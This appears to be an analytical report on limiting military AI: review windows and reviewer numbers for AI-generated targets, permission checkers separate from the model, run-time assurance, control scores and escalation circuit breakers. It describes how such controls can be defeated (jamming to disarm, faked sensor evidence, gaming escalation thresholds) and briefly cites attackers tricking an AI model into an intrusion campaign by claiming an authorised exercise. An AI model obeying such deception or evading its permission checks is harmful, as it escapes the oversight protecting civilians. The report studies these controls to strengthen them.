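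This experiment is useful for setting a decision window mainly because of its design. Participants commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, so the researchers can tell when bad advice turns a correct judgement into a wrong one. Comparing the AI with the human analyst separates trust in machines from a general willingness to take advice. However, the experiment does not vary the time available, so it cannot show whether five more seconds would make participants harder to mislead. It also differs from a typical targeting system, in which the operator sees the machine's answer first.

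ARI argues that people scrutinise a machine's recommendations less when time is short. Even if that is true, a compulsory delay may not restore the scrutiny, because an operator who intends to approve can wait for the five seconds to pass. ARI accepts that operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for each recommendation and commanders who expect them to question it.

Counting refusals would not settle the matter, because an operator who refuses more recommendations may only have become more cautious. Bryant and Smith used a standard measure from signal detection theory that separates discernment from caution. Adapted to the review of targets, it is:

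*discernment = z(share of valid targets approved) − z(share of wrong targets approved)*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. Suppose a reviewer who answers immediately approves 90 percent of valid targets and 50 percent of wrong ones. The score is the first *z* value minus the second, or 1.28. With a five-second delay, the reviewer approves 80 percent of valid targets and 33 percent of wrong ones. Fewer wrong attacks go ahead, but the score is still 1.28, so the reviewer has become more reluctant to approve targets but no better at telling valid ones from wrong ones. If the delay instead left approvals of valid targets at 90 percent and cut approvals of wrong ones to 20 percent, the score would rise to about 2.12.

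A military could run this test with its own operators. It would plant known errors among realistic recommendations, vary the delay from zero to several minutes, and compare the scores. The results would probably differ by weapon and by what else is on the screen. Until then, five seconds is a reasonable guess at the shortest time in which an attentive person might notice something obvious, but the evidence does not show that operators will use the time.

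### Reviewing a thousand targets a day

A few seconds matter most when a weapon is about to fire. In planned air campaigns, the difficulty is that software can propose more targets than staff can examine. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the source of that figure, describes the pace as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 38 days, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, an average of about 342 a day. The paper also cites the book *Project Maven* for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day, though that figure apparently describes the programme's capacity rather than a day in this campaign.

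A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17. The number of reviewers who have to be on duty at any moment is:

*reviewers on duty = targets per hour × hours of review per target*

Suppose reviewing each target takes ten minutes, enough to look at the images, compare them with a second source and check for civilians nearby. A thousand targets a day then need at least seven reviewers constantly on duty, and 5,000 need at least 35. With 12-hour shifts, that means at least 14 and 70 people. If an intelligence analyst and a lawyer must each spend ten minutes on every target, the totals double to 28 and 140.

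These minimums leave almost no slack. Seven people who never pause can complete 1,008 ten-minute reviews in a day, eight more than the 1,000 required. They can keep up only if targets arrive at regular intervals, which is unlikely in a war. A satellite pass or a captured document may produce dozens at once, and reviewers cannot use a quiet hour beforehand to get ahead.

If half of the 1,000 targets arrive within four hours, seven reviewers can check 168 in that time, leaving 332 waiting. The last target in the queue waits almost eight hours. By then, a mobile launcher may have left or a family may have come home. The force would need 21 reviewers to keep up during the busy period. The table gives the minimum number on duty for different review times.

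| Review time per target | 1,000 a day, evenly spread | 1,000 a day, half within four hours | 5,000 a day, evenly spread | 5,000 a day, half within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 | 35 | 105 |

One officer could satisfy a five-second rule for all 5,000 targets in just under seven hours. ARI's minimum would therefore barely restrain a campaign of this kind, because a planning staff could comply fully and still barely read the targets it approves. A House bill proposes that commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This would take more time, but it would also give the reviewer a specific task to do in that time.

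Ten minutes is an assumption, and the real burden could be lighter. Planners may have examined many of the first 1,000 targets before the war began, so that the software mainly put them in order. Staff could also review an isolated radar quickly and keep the long reviews for targets in towns. But someone has to decide which targets get the short review, and if the software decides, its mistakes will affect which targets people check closely. When a queue builds up, the simplest remedy is to shorten the reviews, and a commander who has seen no bad result yet will find that easy to justify.

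According to ARI, the campaign produced targeting errors, and it remains unclear whether human analysts can really assess the software's recommendations. US senators wrote to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth in March 2026 to ask about civilian casualties. Neither the errors nor the letter establishes that the AI caused particular deaths, or that longer reviews would have prevented them.

### When the last step is too late

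Even ten minutes of careful review per target may come too late in the process. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University call human approval of the final strike a solution "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person reviews the strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the reviewer few real choices.

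An officer who receives a ranked list of 50 targets, with a recommended weapon for each, can refuse any of them but does not see the target that the software ranked 51st, or the option of waiting a day for better information. The ranking may also reflect a decision nobody remembers making, such as how heavily to weigh speed against the risk to civilians. The officer could approve every item and still end up with an overall plan they would not have chosen. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that early decision-support systems in intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people perceive before any review begins.

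Annett and Giordano reject human approval of every intermediate step because it would give up the speed that makes the software useful. They would instead build a commander's intentions and limits into the software to shape each automated choice. In their model, a weighting function leaves stable elements, such as the mission's objectives, largely intact and strengthens or weakens the system's rapid reactions depending on the conditions. Devitt's advance control directives also have people deliberate before the fighting, but record the results in a document that people can read.

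Annett and Giordano's diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy. They report no trial of their model, and turning an instruction such as "avoid unnecessary risk to civilians" into numerical weights is a difficult judgement that can go wrong. Even with well-chosen weights, software can mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, and only someone who looks at the particular target is likely to catch that. Annett and Giordano themselves call for compulsory human checkpoints when a situation crosses set escalation thresholds, and for decision logs that others can audit.

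A force could review both the list and the individual targets on it. Before the software ranks anything, a commander would approve the criteria and how much each counts. The display would then show some of the options the software discarded, and for a sample of targets the reviewer would record a judgement before seeing the machine's, as the participants in the aircraft experiment did. Reviewers' quick approvals are easier to trust if they almost never disagree with the software when they judge first. The approvals provide little assurance if reviewers often disagree when they judge first but rarely do when they see the recommendation first. Each of these steps adds minutes per target, so the force needs more reviewers on duty.

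## Enforcing the limits inside the system

A runtime cap or decision window restrains a machine only if some part of the machine applies it. The simplest approach is to write the limit into the AI model's instructions and rely on the model to obey. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli explains that this is not enough, because safeguards inside a model share its blind spots. An enemy who can mislead the model about the situation can often also mislead it about what it may do. In 2025, for example, attackers convinced an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise and used it to carry out most of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations.

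Oktenli would keep those safeguards but leave the binding decision to a separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware that the model does not control. The model would have no direct connection to the weapon's release mechanism. It could only send a request to a permission checker, a small program that is the only component able to pass on the signal to attack. The checker requires no information about how the model works, which suits military units that field software they did not write and cannot fully inspect.

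### One request, step by step

Suppose a loitering munition is searching a valley for enemy artillery. The commander has allowed it to attack artillery inside a marked area until 14:30. At 14:10, the model requests an attack on an object it has classified as a howitzer, and the checker compares the request with the commander's conditions.

| Condition | Requirement in this example | Where the checker gets its information | Main weakness |
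|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Before 14:30 | A clock that the model cannot reset | False time signals, if the clock relies on satellites |
| Place | Munition and target both inside the area | Satellite and inertial navigation | False satellite signals |
| Target class | Artillery | The model's own classification | A confident mistake by the model |
| Sensor health | Clear camera, sensors that agree | Self-tests and comparisons between sensors | Damage or deception that affects all sensors alike |

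The checker can measure time and place without the model, but it has no simple way to recognise a howitzer. It can block a request to attack a bus, but not if the model has mislabelled the bus as a howitzer. A second recognition model could check the first if the two do not share the same faults. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, using different designs is the established defence against shared software faults in nuclear plants.

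Oktenli describes four possible results: act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort. If the howitzer stands alone in a field and the request meets every condition, the checker lets the attack go ahead. If smoke covers the camera, the checker holds the request for a limited time, such as 20 seconds, in case the view clears. If the howitzer is next to a clinic, the checker hands the decision to the operator. If the object is outside the area, or the operator does not reply within 20 seconds, the checker aborts the attack and the munition goes back to searching.

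The clinic case reflects Oktenli's principle that autonomy should depend on the stakes. A system could collect sensor data or change position by itself, because those steps are easy to reverse. A strike that risks irreversible harm near protected civilian sites would need a person's explicit approval. The human would be in the loop for some requests and on the loop for others. This approach depends on a good map of protected sites, which will not include improvised shelters such as a barn where a family is hiding.

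Oktenli describes aborting when nobody replies as failing toward inaction. The open-source drone autopilot PX4 works similarly. For most of its failsafes, the drone first holds for a set number of seconds so that the user can notice, then lands, returns or takes another preset action. A gun that defends a base would need a different default, as it would when a time cap expires.

The situation can change after an operator approves an attack. In an August article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes tying each approval to the evidence behind it, including the sensor image, the target's track, the navigation data and the model version. The approval would lapse if any of these changed before the attack. Taken literally, this would cancel every approval, because a camera produces new images many times a second. Designers would have to decide which changes are large enough to cancel an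 approval, such as a target moving 20 metres or a person walking into view.

### Permissions that expire

An operator can revoke a permission by radio only while the radio works, but a permission with an expiry time ends without a message. The checker compares the expiry time with its own clock and blocks any later request. The clock could be a counter that starts at launch and only runs forwards, so neither the model nor an enemy can turn it back. None of this requires new technology. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* includes a maximum flight time after which the drone returns, although the setting is off by default.

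An expiry time does not help if the checker freezes while the permission is still open. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down unless the software keeps resetting it. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and separate circuitry restarts the computer or puts it into a safe state. NC State's *Dependable Systems* (2025), teaching material on embedded computers, lists watchdogs among the standard safety monitors. A weapon could use one to disable the release signal whenever the checker stopped responding. However, a watchdog detects only software that has stopped, so it would not catch a model that kept running but misidentified every vehicle.

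### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

In run-time assurance, a simple, thoroughly tested controller takes over from complex control software when that software is about to do something dangerous. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha later described as using "simplicity to control complexity".

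The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

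The engineering standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, written mainly for certifying unmanned aircraft. It divides the work among four components:

- An input manager checks incoming data for errors.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold.
- A recovery function produces safe commands.
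- A switch determines whether the aircraft follows those commands or the complex controller's.

The threshold has to lie inside the real limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres a second must stay inside an area. If the system takes two seconds to detect a problem and switch controllers, and the drone needs another 150 metres to turn, the threshold must be at least 250 metres inside the boundary.

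The standard also defines where the method works:

*coverage = situations where a monitor can detect misbehaviour ∩ situations where a recovery function can keep the system safe*

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. A drone about to leave its permitted area meets both, because navigation sensors can detect the problem and a turn can correct it. Nagarajan and colleagues list duration, area, altitude and speed among the limits that run-time assurance can enforce, and a German cargo-drone project uses run-time assurance to end the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence. A drone diving at an ambulance that its model has labelled a troop carrier fails the first condition, because no simple monitor can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. A missile that nobody can recall fails the second, even if a monitor detects the mistake. Run-time assurance is therefore much better suited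 to limits on when and where a weapon may act than to limits on whom it may attack.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the method as a way to restrict what a learned controller may do, because realistic systems cannot yet be completely verified. Engineers can also replace the complex controller without verifying the monitor again, which saves a lot of work when software changes often. For a weapon, this benefit applies only to the limits the monitor covers. A new targeting model could make more mistakes inside the fence, even though the monitor would stop it from flying the drone out.

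A controller that can overrule others can itself cause accidents. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor, and one airliner crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. Nagarajan and colleagues write that a monitor and its recovery function need the same assurance as the function they restrain.

### Getting permission back

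In one scenario in the ASTM standard, the complex controller regains control as soon as its output returns within the threshold. If the output hovers around the threshold, control can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The standard recommends that designers prevent this but does not require it. Oktenli calls the equivalent in a weapon "permission flapping".

Suppose a loitering munition may attack only while its data link works, and an enemy jams the link in bursts. Without a recovery rule, the munition regains permission to attack every time the link returns. A recovery rule could restore permission only after the link has worked for 30 seconds without a break and the operator has then looked at the current picture and confirmed.

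| Seconds | Event | May it attack without a recovery rule? | May it attack with a recovery rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Link works | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Jamming cuts the link | No | No |
| 25 | Link returns | Yes | No, 30-second count starts |
| 29 | Jamming resumes | No | No, count goes back to zero |
| 40 | Link returns | Yes | No, count starts again |
| 45 | Jamming resumes | No | No, count goes back to zero |
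| 60 | Link returns and stays | Yes | No, count starts again |
| 90 | Link has worked for 30 seconds | Yes | No, operator reviews the picture |
| 100 | Operator confirms | Yes | Yes |

Without the rule, permission to attack changes six times in 50 seconds. It returns for four seconds and then for five, which gives an operator little time to assess the scene and object to an attack. If the model generated an attack request at 43 seconds, the attack would go ahead with almost no supervision. The enemy can also choose when permission returns, for example by stopping its jamming just as a decoy comes into view. With the rule, permission changes only twice, but the munition is blocked from attacking for 90 seconds rather than 41.

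Oktenli's principle is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Designers would define in advance what evidence each type of action needs. Testers would then attack the recovery rule with pulsed jamming, decoys and outdated data, and record the weapon's permission state throughout.

"Immediately" also needs a definition, because radio links often drop out briefly. An older version of PX4, documented in a code change by Meier, waited ten seconds by default before treating the link as lost, and had a separate timer for treating it as regained. The delay prevents many needless flights home when a drone is carrying a camera, but it would let a weapon stay authorized for ten seconds after supervision had ended.

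The evidence for Oktenli's approach comes from simulations. In *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, Oktenli (2026) reports 250 runs in a web browser, with faults such as link loss and false satellite signals. The software detected a collapse in sensor reliability within 200 milliseconds, measured by a simulated clock rather than on drone hardware. In a research proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, Oktenli reports an unsafe-action rate of 3.4 percent over 350 simulated runs, compared with 18.7 percent for Simplex switching and 42.3 percent for a single threshold.

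Those are large differences, but Oktenli designed both the system and the test. The proposal is for 75 runs on a small rover that cost $484 to build. In those runs, an unsafe action is a command that exceeds the speed or turn rate allowed at the time. Success would show that the rule can restrain a vehicle with unreliable sensors, but would provide little evidence on whether it can prevent attacks on the wrong targets.

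### Harm from a sequence of permitted steps

Oktenli also warns that a checker that reviews requests one at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. Suppose planning software moves a surveillance drone away from a village road, brings an artillery battery closer, marks a barn as a supply depot and then proposes a strike on it. Each step looks acceptable. The officer who reviews the strike sees a depot and no civilians, because the drone that would have shown them left an hour ago.

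*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" as part of the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as looking up a record) to 1 (final, such as authorising a weapon's release). The software adds up the scores and must ask for renewed permission when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. A swarm also has a joint budget, so that drones cannot each use a little of their own budget and together do something drastic.

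This is a cap on actions, weighted by seriousness. It would catch a long series of small commitments but probably not the strike on the barn, because moving a drone and relocating a battery are easy to reverse and would score close to 0. The harm comes from how the steps combine, which a sum does not capture. Sahoo would also have the software display its planned sequence. An attentive officer might then notice that the drone leaves before the strike, but reviewing the sequence takes time.

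### The Control Quality Score

The budget is one of six inputs to the framework's main metric, the Control Quality Score, which is meant to measure in real time how much control people have over a system. Each input runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Input | What it measures | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | How well the system's reading of orders matches the operator's intent | 0.7 |
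| Correction | How far the system's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted | 0.6 |
| Beliefs | How closely the system's confidence in key judgements matches the operator's | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | How much of the budget remains | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation | How recently the operator confirmed what the system is doing | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | What share of the units respond and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

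*Control Quality Score = the lowest of the six inputs*

Using the lowest input prevents a good result in one area from hiding a bad one in another. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the system may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it may only hold position and protect itself, unless a person authorises a specific action. Below 0.2, it carries out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. A layer outside the model enforces these restrictions by removing the model's access to its tools.

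Sahoo has not tested the score on a real system, but illustrates it with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. False sensor data leads three of them to conclude that a valuable target is nearby, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. One drone then only partly carries out a correction, and the score drops to 0.58, which limits all eight to reversible actions. The commander resets that drone's mistaken assessment, and the score eventually recovers to 0.86. Sahoo chose these numbers for the example and acknowledges that the six inputs still need calibration.

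The example also scores the correction ratio inconsistently. At the start, a ratio of 0.92 counts as 0.92, but later a ratio of 0.4 counts as 0.67, apparently because Sahoo divides it by a target of 0.6. On the original scale, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, right at the edge of the next level of restriction. The budget also stops weapon releases before it is used up. If a commander sets a budget of five and each weapon release scores 1, three releases leave 40 percent of the budget. That lowers the overall score to 0.4, and the system may then take only reversible actions, even though the budget would cover two more releases.

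Better calibration could fix both problems, but measuring the inputs during a mission may be harder. The interpretation input comes from tests in which operators write down beforehand exactly what each order means, and nobody does that for a new order during a battle.

### Jamming a weapon to disarm it

The jamming objection to runtime caps applies to all of these designs, because interference with a weapon's link or sensors makes the checker withdraw permission. Under Sahoo's framework, a system that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions, so an enemy can disarm it by blocking the link. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance" and describes subtler versions. An enemy could fake evidence that a working sensor is compromised, so that operators discard accurate information. It could also make healthy drones look faulty, so that the rest of the swarm cuts them off.

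In reply, Oktenli proposes a reduced set of permitted actions, agreed before the mission, like the fallback for an expired time cap. A munition that is no longer allowed to attack could still report the howitzer's position for another weapon to strike. This works well for short interruptions and slow-moving targets.

The reply leaves most of the problem unsolved under continuous jamming. If the reduced set excludes attacks, the munition cannot attack artillery within the jammer's range while the jammer works. If it allows attacks when several onboard sensors agree, the weapon chooses targets when its information is worst and nobody can stop it. Agreement between sensors may also be weak evidence of a real target, because a heated dummy vehicle can fool a camera and a thermal sensor at once. Ukrainian firms already sell modules that finish an attack after the link is lost, which suggests that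 forces under heavy jamming will choose the set that allows attacks.

The jammer might be a sensible target to keep in the reduced set. It has to transmit to work, and a weapon can home in on the signal with a simple sensor, much as the Harpy does with radar. Keeping it as a target would make jamming riskier, although an enemy could put the transmitter on a hospital roof.

Slow recovery also makes it easier to keep a weapon disarmed. Under the 30-second rule, a one-second burst of jamming every 30 seconds stops the count from ever finishing, so a jammer that transmits about 3 percent of the time could disarm the munition indefinitely. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and treats this as a reason for slow recovery, but it is also a reason against it. One partial solution is to let the operator approve a single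 attack during a gap in the jamming, without restoring the general permission. A 29-second gap may be long enough to send a picture and approve a simple target, but a three-second gap is not.

Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges, so that an enemy cannot time its bursts as precisely. This would also make it harder for the weapon's own commander to predict when it will stop, and would leave a rival less to inspect. Neither measure helps if the link never comes back, so the commander has to decide before launch whether the weapon may still attack when nobody can reach it.

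## Automatic halts when fighting escalates

Caps, review windows and permission checkers each restrain one force's systems. Two forces could both comply with these limits and still escalate into a much bigger fight, because each action may be a permitted response to the enemy's last one. A circuit breaker addresses this by reacting to the exchange as a whole.

### The flash war argument

The defence analyst Paul Scharre warned in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that once militaries have automated for speed, an accident could set off a flash war. He pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use against such spirals.

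Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, in an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, explain why each machine might escalate even if nobody wants a war. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For software built to maximise the chance of winning a battle, more force may always be the best next move. They doubt that requiring human approval would stop the escalation. If a system reported Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and offered several responses, a commander with minutes to choose would probably accept the system's recommendation.

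Nobody has documented a flash war, so the argument relies heavily on the comparison with markets. One difference is that a trading program can send thousands of orders a second, while a howitzer has to reload and a drone has to fly to its target. The fastest spirals would probably occur in cyber operations, jamming and air defence, or between drones already close to each other. A spiral between ground forces would more likely take minutes or hours, which may still be too fast for a headquarters that needs half a day to agree on a response.

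### What happened on May 6, 2010

The market precedent is the "flash crash". Prices were already unsteady that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. These details come from a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length.

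High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the contracts at first, then began passing them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' figures for this "hot potato" trading, 27,000 contracts and 49 percent of the volume at the time. The extra volume created a feedback loop in which the fund's program sold faster as the traders resold more to each other, although few of those trades involved anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

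By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their morning level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as it does automatically when a chain of pending orders would push the price beyond a set range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return. The fund's program, the original cause of the fall, was still selling when the recovery began and didn't stop until 2:51.

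The pause covered one contract on one exchange. Firms that traded individual shares had their own automatic stops, which tripped at different times. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, describes interviews in which these firms said they pulled back because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Procter & Gamble's shares fell by 36 percent. The coordinated pause seems to have helped, but the uncoordinated ones left the market with few buyers, which suggests that armies could run into similar trouble if each installed its own automatic stop.

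Brown, Gould and Hamilton overstate how much the crash was a contest between algorithms. They call high-frequency trading its primary driver, but Berman concluded that these firms followed prices down and did not directly cause the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. The crash began when a person decided to let a machine sell a huge amount with no limit on price or speed. A military equivalent would be an order to destroy every launcher in a region as fast as the software can find them. A runtime cap on that order might prevent more harm than a circuit breaker that trips after the enemy has responded.

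### How exchanges halt trading now

US exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and added breakers for single stocks after the flash crash. The current rules, as the SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets them out, are:

| Breaker | Trigger | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close | 15 minutes, or none from 3:25 p.m. |
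| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13 percent | 15 minutes, or none from 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20 percent | Rest of the day |
| Single stock | Price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |

The band for a single stock moves with its average price over the previous five minutes. For most stocks it extends 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below that average, and it is wider for the lowest-priced ones. The single-stock breaker therefore measures how fast a price is moving, while the market-wide breaker measures how far prices have fallen since the previous day. Designers of a military breaker would also have to choose between measuring how fast fighting is escalating and how far it has escalated from a fixed starting point.

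The single-stock rule triggered 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds on August 24, 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening, according to a later count by SEC staff. The S&P 500 did not fall to the 7 percent threshold, so the rest of the market kept trading. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which are hard to price when some of the shares they hold have stopped trading.

The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), set up by the exchanges at the SEC's request, concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Price quotes became less volatile after trading resumed. But the halts did not stop the decline. On three of the four days the index closed down by more than the 7 percent that had triggered the halt, and on March 16 it closed down 12 percent. The evidence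 is only a before-and-after comparison, and the group's members were exchanges and large trading firms, which have an interest in a rule they run or trade under.

Even among these cooperating institutions, the halts did not happen at the same time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the automatic halt signal, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

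*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined a larger sample of 10,000 trading halts in Europe from April to December 2016. Prices were much less volatile after the halts, according to a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

### Rushing to act before the halt

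A breaker can also cause the event it guards against. Traders who want to sell may rush to do so before an expected halt, and their selling pushes the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, volatility rose sharply as prices neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Market data supported this prediction. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found a narrower effect in Chinese index futures, where sudden price jumps became more likely as a halt approached but volatility stayed level.

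China had a worse experience with its stock-market breaker. It introduced thresholds of 5 and 7 percent in January 2016, the market hit both on two days in the first week, and China then suspended the system. Critics argued that the thresholds were so close together that the first halt made investors rush to sell before the second.

Other studies found the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) reports that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, whether or not traders knew where it was. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back before the March 2020 halts. The effect probably depends on the design, especially on whether the threshold is close to normal conditions and how much participants lose if the halt catches them. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, suggests triggering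 halts by volatility instead of price, because this weakens the pull towards the threshold.

The effect could be stronger in war, because a commander who destroys an airfield just before a halt keeps the advantage during and after it, while a trader who sells in a panic can buy the shares back when the halt ends.

### A breaker for the battlefield

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose applying the idea to military AI in four parts. The first is an "escalation metric", a number calculated from measurable signs such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. The second is a treaty that requires every military AI system to contain a breaker tied to that number. If fighting escalates too quickly, the breaker would temporarily pause or scale back offensive action by all autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Surveillance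 and reconnaissance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

They give no formula, threshold or length for the pause. A small example shows why the missing details matter. Suppose two automated systems face each other across a border. One fires by accident, with a force of 1 on some agreed scale. Each system then answers the other's last move after ten seconds with 20 percent more force:

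*force of the nth reply = 1.2ⁿ*

No single step looks dramatic, but the force grows from 3 at the sixth reply, after one minute, to 237 at the thirtieth, after five minutes. A breaker that halts both sides for 15 minutes once the force passes 10 would trip at the 13th reply, after 2 minutes and 10 seconds, at a force of 10.7. The outcome then depends on what people do during the halt.

| What happens | Force of the 30th move | Time of the 30th move |
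|---|---|---|
| No breaker | 237 | 5 minutes |
| Halt, then both systems carry on as before | 237 | 20 minutes |
| Halt, then both start again from 1 with the same rule | None, because a second halt begins after the 27th move | – |
| Halt, then one side answers with 20 percent less and the other with 20 percent more | 6.2 | 20 minutes |
| Halt, then both sides answer with 20 percent less | 0.2 | 20 minutes |

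The pause by itself delays the escalation but doesn't end it. It helps if someone uses the 15 minutes to change the rule that caused the spiral, or at least to call the other side and explain that the first shot was an accident. In this example, one side can stop the spiral without the other's help. If it replies with 20 percent less than the enemy's last move while the enemy keeps replying with 20 percent more, the exchange shrinks, as it would with any reply below about 83 percent of the enemy's last move.

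If the halt took a minute to reach both sides, as it did with the futures in March 2020, they would exchange six more moves before stopping, and the level of force would reach 32. The magnet effect would be even more dangerous, because a system that predicts a halt at 10 could gain by following a move of 7 with one of 50, which the enemy could not answer for 15 minutes.

### No exchange above the combatants

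Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that a stock exchange can halt trading because it runs the market, and that no one has that control over a war. They propose a treaty requiring a circuit breaker in every system, and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for cooperation. The organisation inspects factories and stockpiles over months and years, so it is a precedent for agreeing on a ban and checking compliance, but not for stopping two armies within seconds. Each side would also need a way to verify that the other's circuit breaker exists and works.

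Even if both sides install the breakers honestly, they might not trip at the same time. An exchange computes one price from trades it has processed itself, but each army would have to estimate the number of combatants and fronts from its own sensors, through smoke, jamming and the enemy's camouflage. If one side's index reaches the threshold five minutes before the other's, that side stops attacking while its opponent continues. A neutral party could compute a shared index from satellite images and send both armies a halt signal, but they would then depend on an outside signal that either could jam or forge.

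The treaty would cover only AI systems. Crewed tanks and artillery that does not rely on AI could keep firing, so a halt would put the side that had automated more of its force at a disadvantage. That side would have good reason to ask for a broader halt, which would amount to an automatic ceasefire. Governments struggle to agree on ceasefires even when they have weeks to negotiate.

### Gaming the index

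A combatant that knows the formula can escalate just slowly enough to avoid a halt. Suppose the breaker trips when the index doubles within ten minutes. An attacker that expands its operation by 6 percent a minute raises the index by only 79 percent in ten minutes, so it never trips the breaker, but after an hour the operation is 33 times its original size. A second threshold on the total would stop this, much as the market-wide breaker halts trading during a slow slide that never takes a single stock outside its band. But a limit on the total would also halt every large war soon after it began, including one that both governments had chosen to fight.

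An army could also trip the breaker on purpose. After seizing a bridge, it might launch many cheap decoy drones to inflate the count of combatants and fronts, which would halt the counterattack. Keeping the thresholds secret would make both tricks harder, and Clapham's result suggests that secrecy need not encourage panic. But secret thresholds are difficult to combine with a treaty, because each party has to know what it has agreed to install.

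### Who gains from a pause

Brown, Gould and Hamilton themselves raise the objection that a breaker may favour an aggressor who reaches its main objectives without tripping it. They reply that designers could make the index sensitive to subtler forms of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond proportionately without escalating further. They add that even if defenders suffer short-term tactical defeats, it is worth it to keep a skirmish from growing into a broader war.

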